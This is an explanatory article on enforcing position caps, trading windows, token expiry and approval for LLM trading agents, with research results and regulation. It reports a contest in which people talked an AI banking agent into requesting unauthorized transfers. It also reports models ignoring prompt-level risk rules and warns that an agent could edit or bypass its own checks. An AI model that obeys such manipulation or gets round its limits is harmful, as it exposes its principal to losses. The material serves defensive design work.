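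An issuer-level limit applies to an agent's combined holdings of a company's securities. With a limit of $5,000 per issuer, an agent that holds $4,000 of a company's class A shares could buy only another $1,000 of its class C shares. The limit also forces the agent to spread its purchases across companies, which it may not do otherwise. Zhu and Cai cite research in which AI-managed household portfolios could be concentrated without earning statistically significant abnormal returns.

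A sector limit does the same for a whole industry. If the principal allows $8,000 in healthcare, the agent can't put $25,000 into five drug companies that all depend on the same change in the law. A sector limit of zero for biopharma would have blocked Panuwat's purchase if it also covered options.

| Limit | Data that the broker needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Look-through exposure | Every fund's holdings, weights and daily multiple | Holdings may have changed since the fund published them |
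| Issuer | The issuer and parent company of every security | Companies inside funds, unless the broker also looks through |
| Sector | An industry classification for every company | Links between companies in different sectors |

Most US exchange-traded funds publish their holdings every business day. Other funds may publish less often and with a delay, and the calculation has to be repeated for a fund that holds other funds. Issuer data has to include parent companies, because subsidiaries have their own legal entity identifiers. Sector data depends on judgment. A widely used classification puts Amazon among consumer companies because of its retail business, although much of its profit comes from cloud computing. A limit on technology stocks using that classification would not cover Amazon, and no sector limit would account for a link between an airline and its engine supplier.

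If the data for a fund is missing, the broker can't calculate the exposure and should refuse the purchase. A principal who permits only two stocks and one fund can check the fund by hand, which takes less work than automated look-through. Before adding the fund to the list, the principal can look up its largest holdings and whether it uses leverage, then repeat this every few months. Automated look-through becomes worthwhile when the list contains a category with hundreds of funds that nobody will check by hand.

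## Trading hours, expiry and changes to the limits

An agent can satisfy every check on size, position and instrument and still trade at a bad time. Three clocks restrict when it can trade:

| Clock | Setting in the running example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Market session | 9:30 to 16:00 on exchange business days | The exchange |
| Trading window | 10:00 to 15:30, New York time | The principal |
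| Token lifetime | Until 16:00 on Friday, November 20, 2026 | The principal or the broker |

Shajari's trading profile also keeps these separate, treating market availability as a platform capability, session conditions as a constraint on the agent, and the period of validity as its own field. Any one of the three can block an order that the other two would allow. An order at 15:45 on Wednesday is blocked because the window has closed, even though the market is open and the token is valid. An order at 11:00 the following Monday falls within market hours and the window, but is blocked because the token has expired.

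A closed market may only delay an order, because many brokers accept orders at any hour and hold them until the next opening. Suppose the principal has renewed the token and the agent sends an order at 11:00 on Thanksgiving Day. The order passes because the time is inside the window, but it could then execute at 9:30 on Friday, half an hour before the window opens. To prevent this, the broker has to check both that the time is inside the window and that the market is open.

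### Time zones, holidays and half-days

The example token gives the window in the zone `America/New_York`, which is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter and four hours behind in summer. If a programmer wrote a fixed difference of five hours instead, the window would be correct in November but would shift to 11:00–16:30 local time when New York's clocks go forward on March 14, 2027. The agent would lose an hour in the morning and could send orders for half an hour after the market closes.

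A principal in London who writes the window in London time has the same problem for two weeks, because British clocks go forward on March 28. The token's expiry time isn't affected, because it is stored as a count of seconds that doesn't depend on the time zone.

The broker also needs the exchange's calendar. On half-days, such as December 24, 2026, the regular session ends at 13:00. A window that runs until 15:30 would then include two and a half hours of after-hours trading, which the principal meant to exclude. A safer window would run from 30 minutes after the opening until 30 minutes before the close. On a half-day, it would end at 12:30 without anyone having to edit the token.

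The broker should use its own clock to check whether an order falls within permitted trading hours. A language model has the current time only if the software includes it in the model's input, and that input may be out of date when the model finishes a long piece of reasoning. A timestamp that the agent attaches to its order is no more reliable than its own estimate of the order's value. The broker also has to choose when to check the time. If trading hours end at 15:30 and an order arrives at 15:29 but waits two minutes for a person's approval, it would pass a check on arrival but fail a second check just before sending.

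### Overnight trading in December 2026

The trading window matters more when the market is open longer. Five US exchanges planned to start overnight trading on Sunday, December 6, 2026. Walia (2026), in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*, lists them as Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X National Exchange, and notes that the SEC's approval was conditional. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours.

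National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives the new schedule in New York time:

| Session | Hours |
|---|---|
| Overnight | 21:00 to 4:00 |
| Pre-market | 4:00 to 9:30 |
| Regular | 9:30 to 16:00 |
| After-hours | 16:00 to 20:00 |
| Daily pause | 20:00 to 21:00 |

The trading week runs from Sunday at 21:00 to Friday at 20:00. Before a holiday, trading generally stops at 20:00 on the last trading day and resumes at 21:00 on the holiday if the next day is a business day.

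Not every agent will have access to these sessions. According to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation planned to offer them from the first night. As of December 2, Robinhood, Charles Schwab, Webull and Public had not announced whether they would. But these four already offer overnight trading in some stocks and funds through systems outside the exchanges, so a principal who uses one of them may still need a trading window.

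The exchanges have added some protection overnight by generally executing only limit orders and requiring trades to stay within a price band. According to National Law Review, the bottom of the band is usually 20 percent below the official closing price or the last sale as of 19:30, whichever is lower. The top is 20 percent above the higher of the two. If AAA closes at $50 and last trades at $52 in the evening, it can trade overnight between $40 and $62.40, so an order can still fill at a very poor price.

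The broker's size check also depends on current prices. In the US, securities information processors (SIPs) combine the exchanges' quotes and trades into a single feed. The SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (2026) announced that the SEC had approved longer hours for the feed. With the feed running overnight, a broker has less reason to value an order at 3:00 a.m. using the previous afternoon's price.

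Stock splits, spin-offs, mergers and ticker changes are among eight corporate actions that trigger an overnight halt. The halt starts between 20:00 and 21:00 on the evening before the change, and trading is due to resume at 8:00. This gives brokers a night to update their instrument lists and any caps set in shares. Trading can also halt for other reasons, such as important news. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that if a stock's primary exchange halts trading in it, Nasdaq must also halt it during the night session until the primary exchange resumes trading.

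The new session makes day names ambiguous, because Tuesday's trading day starts at 21:00 on Monday. Suppose the principal prohibits trading on Tuesday because AAA is about to report its results. If the broker reads this as the calendar day, the agent can still trade after 21:00 on Monday, when the exchange's Tuesday session has already begun. National Law Review advises companies to resolve the same ambiguity in their insider trading policies by specifying times and time zones.

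NinjaTrader resets its daily count of traded contracts when a contract's session moves to the next trade date. If a stockbroker reset a limit of ten orders a day in the same way, an agent could place ten orders before 20:00 and ten more just after 21:00. Both batches would comply with the limit, but a principal who thinks in calendar days might not expect twenty orders in one evening.

### Orders that outlive the window

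Suppose AAA trades at $50.40 on Wednesday and the agent sends a limit order at 15:29 to buy 80 shares at $50. The window closes at 15:30, so the broker accepts the order. At 15:47 the price falls to $50 and the order executes. This breaks no rule, because the window restricts only when the agent may send orders, and the exchange has no information about it.

How long the order can wait depends on an instruction called its time in force:

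| Time in force | Latest possible execution of the 15:29 order |
|---|---|
| Immediate or cancel | Moments after it arrives |
| Good until a set time, here 15:30 | 15:30 |
| Day order for the regular session | 16:00 |
| Good until cancelled | Possibly weeks later, after the token has expired |

The case in the last row is the most serious. A good-until-cancelled order can execute long after the principal thinks the agent's authority has ended, because the token's expiry only stops new requests.

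The cleanest solution would be for the broker to require every order to expire by the end of the window, but some brokers and exchanges may not support expiry at an exact minute. Requiring immediate-or-cancel orders would also close the gap, but it would prevent the agent from waiting for a better price. With AAA at $50.40, the exchange would immediately cancel the order at $50, and the agent would have to keep resending it. Exchanges can also have their own expiry rules. Traders Union's *Nasdaq rule change takes effect for 23-hour trading transition* (2026) reports that Nasdaq will cancel outstanding orders just before its night session ends.

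If the order can't carry a suitable expiry, the broker can cancel it at 15:30. The order may still execute in the fraction of a second before the cancellation reaches the exchange, so the broker might send the cancellation a little early. The broker should not cancel every order, because cancelling the agent's stop order to sell AAA when the price falls to $45, for example, would leave the position unprotected overnight. Cancelling only orders that could increase a position avoids this.

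The trading window should never block cancellations. If the broker applies it to every tool that changes the account, an agent that notices a mistake at 15:31 can't cancel the order it sent at 15:29.

Auctions and halts can also move an execution outside the window. An agent could send an order at 15:20 for the closing auction at 16:00, so the principal has to prohibit that type of order to keep the agent out of the auction. A halt causes an unplanned delay. If trading in AAA stops at 15:22 and resumes at 15:40 at a very different price, a buy order sent at 15:20 could execute based on outdated information, though never above its limit price.

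### Thin markets and urgent exits

A trading-hours window keeps the agent from sending orders when few other people are trading. Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* cites SEC staff data that put overnight trading at 0.8 percent of the dollar volume of US stock trading. UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*, relaying a Euronews report, puts the share at 0.9 percent in August, with average daily overnight volume up 359 percent from a year earlier.

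The gap between the best bid and the best offer usually widens when there are fewer traders. If AAA has a bid of $49.98 and an offer of $50.02 during the day, buying 100 shares and then selling them costs $4. At a bid of $49.50 and an offer of $50.50, the same two trades cost $100. An agent that trades often could lose a lot this way without ever placing a large order.

The window also keeps the agent from starting new trades while the principal is asleep. If the agent repeats a faulty $4,000 purchase at 11:00, the principal may see a notification within minutes, but at 3:00 the mistake could go unnoticed until morning.

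The disadvantage is that prices keep moving while the agent can't trade. A Bloomberg analysis that Gupta summarizes found that about 5 percent of trading in S&P 500 futures, but 14 percent of the daily variance in their price, occurs between 21:00 and 4:00. On nearly 44 percent of weeknights, at least one major story about a US-listed company breaks while the regular exchanges are closed. The chance that a story concerns AAA on any given night is much lower, because there are thousands of listed companies, but when one does, the agent may have a good reason to sell.

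Suppose the agent holds 400 shares of AAA, worth $20,000 at $50 each. Bad news arrives at 21:30, and the best overnight bid is $46. If AAA trades at $42 when the trading window opens at 10:00, waiting has cost the principal $1,600 compared with selling at $46. If the price has recovered to $49, waiting has saved $1,200. Nobody knows at 21:30 which will happen, so the window's cost in emergencies is hard to estimate in advance.

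The principal could exempt sales of shares that the account already owns. This would let the agent sell a falling stock overnight, but it would also let it sell the whole holding because of a false rumour. A compromise is to let the agent send the principal an urgent request to approve the sale. Even an agent with full permission to trade overnight can't be sure of finding a buyer. If the news makes AAA worth only $35 and the lower limit of the price band is $40, there may be no buyers at any price the exchange allows.

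### Revoking access and editing limits

NinjaTrader's 80-minute access token comes with a refresh token that the agent's software can exchange for a new access token. The refresh token lasts about 26 hours, and each exchange invalidates it and provides a new one. Software that refreshes at least once a day can therefore stay connected indefinitely without another login.

Short token lifetimes limit how long a stolen access token works, but they don't end the agent's authority. If a principal wants authority to end on Friday at 16:00, the server must also refuse to renew the token after that time. The simplest way to do this is to store an end time for the grant, separate from the expiry of each token.

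A customer who wants to restrict the agent sooner has three options at NinjaTrader:

| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Revoke the connection | Immediately |
| Edit a risk limit | At the agent's next tool call |
| Edit a permission | When the software next refreshes its access token |

If the customer removes the agent's permission to trade at 11:00, the agent may still be able to trade until about 12:20. Revoking the connection stops the agent sooner, but also prevents it from closing its positions or cancelling its orders. Lowering the exposure limit below the current position seems better when the customer wants an orderly exit, because from the next call the agent can't open positions but can still close them.

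None of these changes cancels an order that has already reached the market. Robinhood customers can disconnect an agent with a tap, but a disconnected agent can't use its tool for cancelling orders. The customer should disconnect the agent first and then cancel its orders by hand, because a connected agent could place new ones. Under Robinhood's agreement for employee testers, switching on the setting that requires approval for each trade also doesn't withdraw orders the agent has already submitted.

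Lowering a limit can also leave working orders that would breach it. Suppose the agent holds $8,000 in shares and has $6,000 in working buy orders when the principal cuts the position cap from $25,000 to $10,000. The holdings are within the new cap, but if the broker only checks new orders, the working orders can still fill and take the position to $14,000. The broker should cancel enough of them to fit the new cap, or at least show the principal which ones could take the position over it.

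Cboe lets exchange members apply new limits immediately or from the next trading date, but the immediate option is available only on its website, not through the interface for automated requests. A member's own program therefore can't tighten a limit during the day. Cboe also deletes any existing rule that a newly uploaded file leaves out, so a member who uploads a file to tighten one limit could remove the others by accident. A broker that accepts edits from principals can avoid this by changing only the fields that the principal has edited and showing the complete result before applying it.

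Overnight trading also affects when changes to limits apply. Cboe planned to move the cutoff for next-day changes on its EDGX exchange from 3:30 to 20:30, starting December 7, 2026. Under the old cutoff, a change uploaded at 2:00 on Tuesday for the next trading date applied on Tuesday. Under the new one, Tuesday's session has already started by then, so the change presumably applies on Wednesday.

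A broker could apply reductions to a limit immediately, because a delay can lose money, and make increases wait until the next day. Waiting for an increase usually means only a missed trade, and it would give the principal time to reconsider a higher limit requested by an overconfident agent.

### Authority that shrinks when conditions change

A principal who is asleep or busy can't tighten the limits when the market changes. Shajari's system automatically reduces the agent's authority, within the principal's ceiling, when the agent's test results no longer apply.

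In his sample profile, one test result supports trust in the model and its strategy only if volatility and other market conditions are normal or somewhat elevated, the agent is running the tested version of the model, and its market data is no more than 30 seconds old. If market conditions move outside that range, the test result is still genuine but no longer applies. The system then works out which claims about the agent have lost their support, and the principal's policy determines how far to reduce the agent's authority.

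Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and ran several controlled tests:

| Change in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The market enters an untested state, then returns to normal | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; both are restored afterwards |
| The same kind of change under two different policies | A cautious policy allows $1,000 and no live trading; a more tolerant one allows $5,000 and live trading |
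| Another model replaces the tested one | The agent's authority shrinks, but Shajari gives no figures |
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing changes |

In the first test, the principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed $10,000 in normal conditions. The policy limit then fell to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading, while its model, instructions, tools and credentials stayed the same. The loss of live trading mattered more than the lower limit because the agent could no longer place a real order of any size. It could only propose orders for a simulated account, and someone else had to approve and release them.

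The two policies started from the same facts and ceiling but reached different limits. So although the system can determine that a test result no longer applies, it can't determine how much trading is acceptable without it. That depends on the principal's tolerance for risk, as it does with a fixed cap. If the principal writes a careless policy, the system would reliably enforce the careless limits that result.

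The tests are limited evidence. Shajari developed the framework, the software and the test scenarios himself, and he has applied for two patents in this area. The tests show that the software follows his rules, but not whether those rules would prevent losses. In the market test, he changed a variable to signal an untested market, so the test didn't show whether a monitor would recognize a real disturbance, which has to happen before the agent's authority can shrink. The tests used a simulated broker, and some covered individual mechanisms instead of the complete path of an order.

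Shajari also found that the system takes about 3.6 microseconds on average to recalculate an agent's authority. But he measured this with a configuration for computer security, not on the trading path, and the figure excludes the network, databases, the language model and the broker. The calculation itself seems fast, but the result doesn't show how quickly a trading agent's limits would change in practice.

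Shajari did not compare the prototype with a simpler system, such as short-lived approvals combined with fixed rules. His profile includes a fixed rule that removes the agent's permission to place orders when the market status is "halted". A few such rules might be enough for a principal with two stocks and one fund. For example, the broker could stop purchases of AAA once its price has fallen by 10 percent in a day. Shajari's approach seems more useful for a firm with many agents, where one change can affect many test results.

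Automatically reducing an agent's authority can also block an urgent exit. Markets are most likely to leave the tested range during a crash, and an agent that loses all permission to trade live then can't sell. Shajari's vocabulary includes separate actions for reducing and closing a position, so a principal could keep allowing those actions while removing permission to buy.

### Orders approved under an older version

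An agent's authority may be reduced after an order is approved but before it is executed. Suppose the broker's software approves an $8,000 order under a $10,000 limit and places it in a queue, and the limit then falls to $1,000. If the next program checks only that the order was approved, it sends an order for eight times the current limit. OWASP, an organization that publishes software security guidance, describes a similar case in which a purchasing agent continues to act under an old approval after the user has lowered its spending limit.

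Shajari's system prevents this with a version number, which he calls an authority epoch. The number increases whenever the agent's authority changes, and the system records the current number in each approval. In the prototype's test, the system approved an action under version 1, then a change in conditions reduced the agent's authority and started version 2. When the agent tried to use the old approval, the software rejected it with the error `AuthorityPreempted`, and the simulated broker received no order. In the comparison case, where the only change was unrelated to trading, the approval remained valid and the order went through.

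A broker could use the same technique for the example token. If the principal lowered the single-order cap from $5,000 to $2,000, every approved order still in the queue would need a new check. A new version could also start when the trading window closes, so that an order approved at 15:29 could not leave the queue at 15:31.

The protection ends once the exchange accepts the order. A small gap also remains before that, because the limit may change between the last check and the order's arrival. Shajari notes that closing this gap would require the receiving system to take part in the check, for example by comparing version numbers itself. The prototype did not test this with an outside broker.

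The prototype has one version number for all of an agent's authority, so a change to any limit invalidates every pending approval. If the principal extends the trading window by ten minutes, an approved order to sell AAA must go through the checks again, even though nothing relevant to it has changed. Shajari warns that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly creating false signs of trouble, which would shrink the agent's authority and invalidate its pending approvals. Separate version numbers for different tasks or types of order could limit the disruption, but he has not built them.

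## Where the limits are checked

Tightening a limit helps only if some component between the model and the market checks the new value. The principal's $5,000 cap could be in any of five places:

| Place | Information available there | Who can change the limit | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The text that the software gives the model | The principal or developer, though other text can work against it | The order goes ahead with no sign of a problem |
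| The agent's own code | This agent's tool calls and the account data it requests | Whoever runs the agent, and possibly the agent itself | The order reaches the broker unchecked |
| A gateway before the tool call | The tool calls of every agent connected to it | The gateway's administrator | Trading stops or orders pass unchecked, depending on the settings |
| The broker | All orders, holdings and cash in the account | The broker, and the customer where the broker allows it | Only the exchange's much wider limits remain |
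| The exchange | The orders that brokers send to that exchange | The broker, within the exchange's rules | The trade usually stands |

Suppose the agent mistakenly orders 800 shares of AAA at $50, worth $40,000, and the account has $100,000 in cash. The exchange is unlikely to stop the order. MIAX's default size cap is 25,000 shares, and exchanges normally have no record of what a broker's customer allows an agent to do. The order also passes the broker's credit check because the account has enough cash, so only a check against the principal's own cap would stop it.

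A check near the model has more context but less complete order records than one near the market. The agent's own code may have the principal's message asking for "about $4,000" of AAA, so it could flag a $40,000 order as a mistake even if the cap were higher. The broker receives the order without that message, but it also receives orders from the principal's phone, from a second agent and from a thief with a copied token, none of which pass through the first agent's code.

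### Instructions to the model

The easiest place to put a limit is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The principal can write a cap there without the broker's help, but the prompt doesn't enforce it. The model may miscalculate an order's value, or give more weight to a news article urging a large purchase than to the cap. In a long session, the software may also drop the cap when it shortens earlier text.

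Even a low failure rate matters for an agent that trades often. If the model breaks the instruction with probability *p* on each order, and the orders are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* orders is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each order independently has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 40 percent after 50 orders and 92 percent after 250. Real errors probably cluster, because a misunderstanding that produces one oversized order can produce another.

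Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Forecasting* that prompt-level risk guidance "was frequently ignored" in an earlier trading experiment, and that only hard-coded limits held. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes that experiment, gave six models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on real-world events. The prompts included guidance on position sizes and portfolio risk, while the software blocked any trade that the account could not pay for or that would put more than 15 percent of the account's value into one market.

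All six models lost between 16 and 31 percent of their money. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models ignored the guidance, so the claim by Wang and colleagues is their own interpretation. The losses don't show whether the models ignored it, because most of the contracts they held to the end were about the weather, and a model can follow every rule on position size and still predict the weather badly.

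Two later experiments measured compliance directly. In one of them, *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded shares and crypto with simulated money for about 30 days. In one version, the prompt contained hard constraints and softer preferences, and a program checked each decision against them. GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 68.2 percent on the hard constraints. Combined scores for hard and soft rules, from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.612 for Qwen3-Max to 0.872 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The models fell short even though the prompt told them to state which rules they had checked. Newer models may do better, but a size check that misses even one in a hundred oversized orders would be a poor safeguard.

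Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, compared a prompt with enforced checks. In a simulated market, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to keep offering both to buy and to sell. Sometimes a new order matched one of its own waiting orders, so the model traded with itself:

| Condition | Sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself |
|---|---|
| No reminder and no checks | 10 of 30 |
| One-sentence reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 |
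| Enforced checks, no reminder | 0 of 30 |

The checks guarantee zero self-trades because they reject any order that would trade against the account's own orders. They also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15 percent, mainly through a separate rule limiting how many price levels it could use at once. The reminder had no detectable effect on Sonnet's trading volume. It reduced trading by Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that rarely traded with itself, and brought no measurable benefit.

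A principal can reasonably put the cap in the prompt as well as at an enforcement point. The model can then plan orders that fit the cap, so the broker has fewer to reject.

### The agent's own code

Code that runs between the model's reply and the tool call can apply a cap exactly. FinAgent Orchestration's default cap of $25 per order works this way. Wang and colleagues' agent has caps on each trade, on total exposure and on all contracts that depend on the same event. It also stops opening positions once the account has fallen by a set percentage from its peak.

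Code enforces bad settings as reliably as good ones. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two groups of agents, attributes their behavior more to the surrounding software than to the models' reasoning. For example, a slider kept the agents' leverage fixed while market volatility varied almost sixfold.

Some prototypes use a language model to turn a written policy into code. Xia and colleagues warn that this adds unpredictability to a layer that should be predictable. For example, the model could translate "No more than $5,000 at a time" as a cap per order on one occasion and a cap per stock on another. The principal should confirm the resulting numbers once, and the software should then keep them fixed.

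Programmed limits don't always hold. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports one breach of a position limit among agents with programmed trading rules, although 97.5 percent of losses stayed within the declared budgets.

A check in the agent's code is weak mainly because it covers only orders that pass through that code. A developer may turn the check off for a test and forget to turn it back on. An agent with permission to edit files and run programs may be able to change the check or send orders to the broker without it. The broker would accept those orders because the token is genuine.

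### A gateway before the tool call

A gateway separates the decision to allow an action from the agent's code. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport. The agent has a signed credential that lists its capabilities and limits. When the model requests a tool call, the agent's software holds the call and sends its details to a policy service. The service compares them with fixed rules, without using a language model, and returns a decision with a signed record of it. If the credential is invalid or the service is down, the default is to refuse the call.

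The sample credential happens to use the same numbers as the running example, $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, but the daily figure is a spending budget rather than a position cap. The current version evaluates each call separately, so for now the design seems better suited to the single-order cap than to limits on totals. Uchibeke plans to add running totals in the next version.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency. That would be far too slow for an exchange, but it adds little to the seconds an agent takes to produce each reply.

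To test the design, Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest had five levels. At the easiest, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the policy allowed nearly all the rest. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

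This comparison is weaker evidence about the gateway than it appears. The policy at the hardest level had a limit of $0 and no permitted capabilities, so the agent could not have made a legitimate transfer either. A trading gateway has to allow a $4,000 order and refuse a $40,000 one, and comparing the contest's two extremes does not measure how well it does that. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system and runs the contest.

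The sessions in which participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate are more informative. The model requested the transfer, but persuading it had not changed the policy, and the policy service rejected the request because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list.

The gateway cannot check a call that does not reach it. The Open Agent Passport depends on the agent's software to hold every call until the gateway returns a decision. If that software also stores the broker's token, a faulty or compromised version could send an order directly to the broker. It is safer for the gateway to keep the broker's token and give the agent a credential that works only at the gateway.

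### How many agents have a limit they cannot clear

In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined which safeguards options-trading agents have. They screened 765 software projects on GitHub, found 215 that qualified, and also searched brokers' documentation and the research literature. From these sources they selected 26 systems for detailed scoring, including every broker interface they found and every qualifying GitHub project with at least 20 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

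Each system was scored on 18 safeguards, based on public code and documentation. A safeguard received full marks if something outside the model enforced it, and partial marks if it depended on an instruction to the model, if it was optional, or if the agent could clear it. For limits on orders, full marks required at least one control that applied to every order and that the agent could not clear. This could be a cap on size, value or loss, or mandatory approval by a person.

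| Group | Systems that can place orders | With a limit the agent cannot clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars | 7 | 1 |
| Less popular projects, chosen for varied designs | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 10 |

The total of 10 in 22 probably overstates how common such limits are. Wang and Saxena picked the projects in the third group to cover unusual designs and warn against treating that group as typical. Outside that group, only 4 of 15 systems had such a limit. Two of those four, the interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, appear to qualify because a person must approve every order, so they may have no numeric cap for the agent.

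Robinhood received partial marks for its limits on orders and full marks for restricting the agent to a dedicated account. Webull's interface code included controls on order value and quantity, but the part that validated options orders never ran them. A principal who read only the feature list could have believed that a cap was in force.

Two systems enforced eight safeguards each, the most of any, while no broker interface enforced more than three. Those two systems had zero and three stars on GitHub. In one of them, a fixed program checks each possible trade first, and the model can only decline trades the program has approved, so the model can't enlarge an order.

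The scores are based on the documentation and code at one point in time, not on how the systems behave in use. One person did the initial scoring, and a language model assisted with the 13 systems added later. Nobody independently rescored the systems, so a few borderline cases could change. The sample covers only agents that can trade options, although several of the broker interfaces also handle shares.

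### What the law requires of brokers

When the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check beforehand. Some relied on the customer's assurance that controls were in place. The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

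The rule's checks on order size, totals and restricted securities apply before an order reaches the market. The broker must set thresholds for totals for each customer and for itself, and narrower ones where appropriate, for example by industry or security.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can hand some of them to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker and better placed to apply them. So a private person's gateway or an agent's own code cannot replace the broker's checks. The rule doesn't seem to stop a broker from letting customers set stricter limits of their own, as NinjaTrader does. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

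The EU's equivalent is a 2016 regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6. Article 15 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and it is more specific about the checks:

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Limits on price and size | Price collars and maximums for order value and volume |
| Totals | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and the broker | Market and credit risk limits suited to the firm's capital and strategy |
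| Repetition | Price and size limits over a short period, and a check for duplicates | A maximum number of messages and a limit on repeated executions |
| Instruments | Block what the broker or customer may not trade | Block a trader's orders in instruments the trader has no permission for |

The EU's limit on repeated executions requires a system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. If an agent keeps repeating a $4,000 purchase, this limit could stop it before it reaches its position cap. Article 15 also requires firms to count every order toward the limits when they send it, rather than when it executes.

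The EU regulation allows a firm to override its controls and send a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. An equivalent rule for AI agents would bar the agent and its developer from releasing a blocked order.

Neither set of rules requires a broker to offer the principal a $5,000 cap on an agent. Both mainly serve to keep the firm solvent and the market orderly, and one customer's unwanted $40,000 purchase does not threaten either.

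### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

A firm can exceed its position limit by billions of dollars if the limit is not connected to the software that sends orders. This happened at Knight Capital, a large US broker, according to the SEC's 2013 order against it.

Knight had installed new code on its order router, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. On that server, a setting intended for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending small orders without detecting that the customer's order had already been filled.

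In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Long and short positions together reached more than 3,000 times the limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control on its orders. Staff could watch the positions on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits or give automatic alerts, and it was slow and inaccurate during the heavy trading.

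Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router. The customers' orders were normal, so checking them more strictly would not have helped. If a broker checks an agent's $4,000 order and then passes it to a program that splits it into 20 smaller orders, the broker needs another check after the split that compares the total of the smaller orders with the original.

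Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

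### Approval by a person

A broker can also have the principal approve each order before sending it. Robinhood does this by default for its in-app agents. According to Wang and Saxena, only 3 of the 26 systems required a person's approval for every order in every configuration they documented.

Approval can catch mistaken orders that are within every limit. If the principal asked for $400 of BBB and the agent proposes $4,000 of AAA, the order passes all four checks in the running example. But the principal would probably notice the mistake, because they are the only person in the process who definitely knows what the instruction meant.

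Reviewing orders takes more attention as their number grows. If reviewing an order properly takes a minute, an agent that places 20 orders a day takes up 20 minutes of the principal's time each day. After a few weeks of sensible proposals, many people would start approving orders without reading them, much as the trader at Citigroup clicked past 711 warnings.

Approval also causes delay. Suppose the agent proposes at 11:00 to buy 80 shares of AAA at no more than $50. The principal is in a meeting and does not approve the order until 11:40. If the price has risen to $51, the order stays unfilled and may never execute. If bad news has pushed the price down to $46, the order executes at once, although the agent's reasons for buying may no longer apply. For an urgent sale of 400 shares, each 50-cent drop in the price during the wait costs $200.

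An approval should therefore expire after a few minutes, and the broker should repeat its checks just before sending the order. The broker should also refuse an order for $6,000 even if the principal has approved it. To buy that much, the principal can first raise the cap in a separate decision.

If the agent writes the summary on the principal's approval screen, it may repeat any mistake it made in the order. The broker should therefore calculate the order's value itself and show what the total position would be after the trade. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the approval request through a channel the agent doesn't control and making the approval valid only for that exact order. At the broker tastytrade, the agent must request a trial run of an order and then present the resulting code within 60 seconds to place it. Because the same agent does both, this confirms only that the two requests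 match.

Even a careful principal sees only the proposed order, not the text that led to it. A $4,000 purchase of AAA based on a false news report looks the same as one based on real news.

Requiring approval only for orders above a set amount reduces the principal's work. If 2 of an agent's 30 daily orders exceed a $2,000 threshold, the principal reviews 2 orders instead of 30. Nobody reviews the other 28, which could total $56,000 a day, so only the enforced limits restrict them.

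## What a series of permitted orders can still do

Suppose the agent in the running example buys $25,000 of AAA in five orders of $5,000 and then sells it all in five more. Every order is within the single-order cap, and the holding never exceeds the position cap. If buying and selling together cost 0.1 percent of the $25,000, the agent loses $25. If it does this 100 times in a day, it loses $2,500, a tenth of the position cap, and the broker has no reason to refuse any of the orders.

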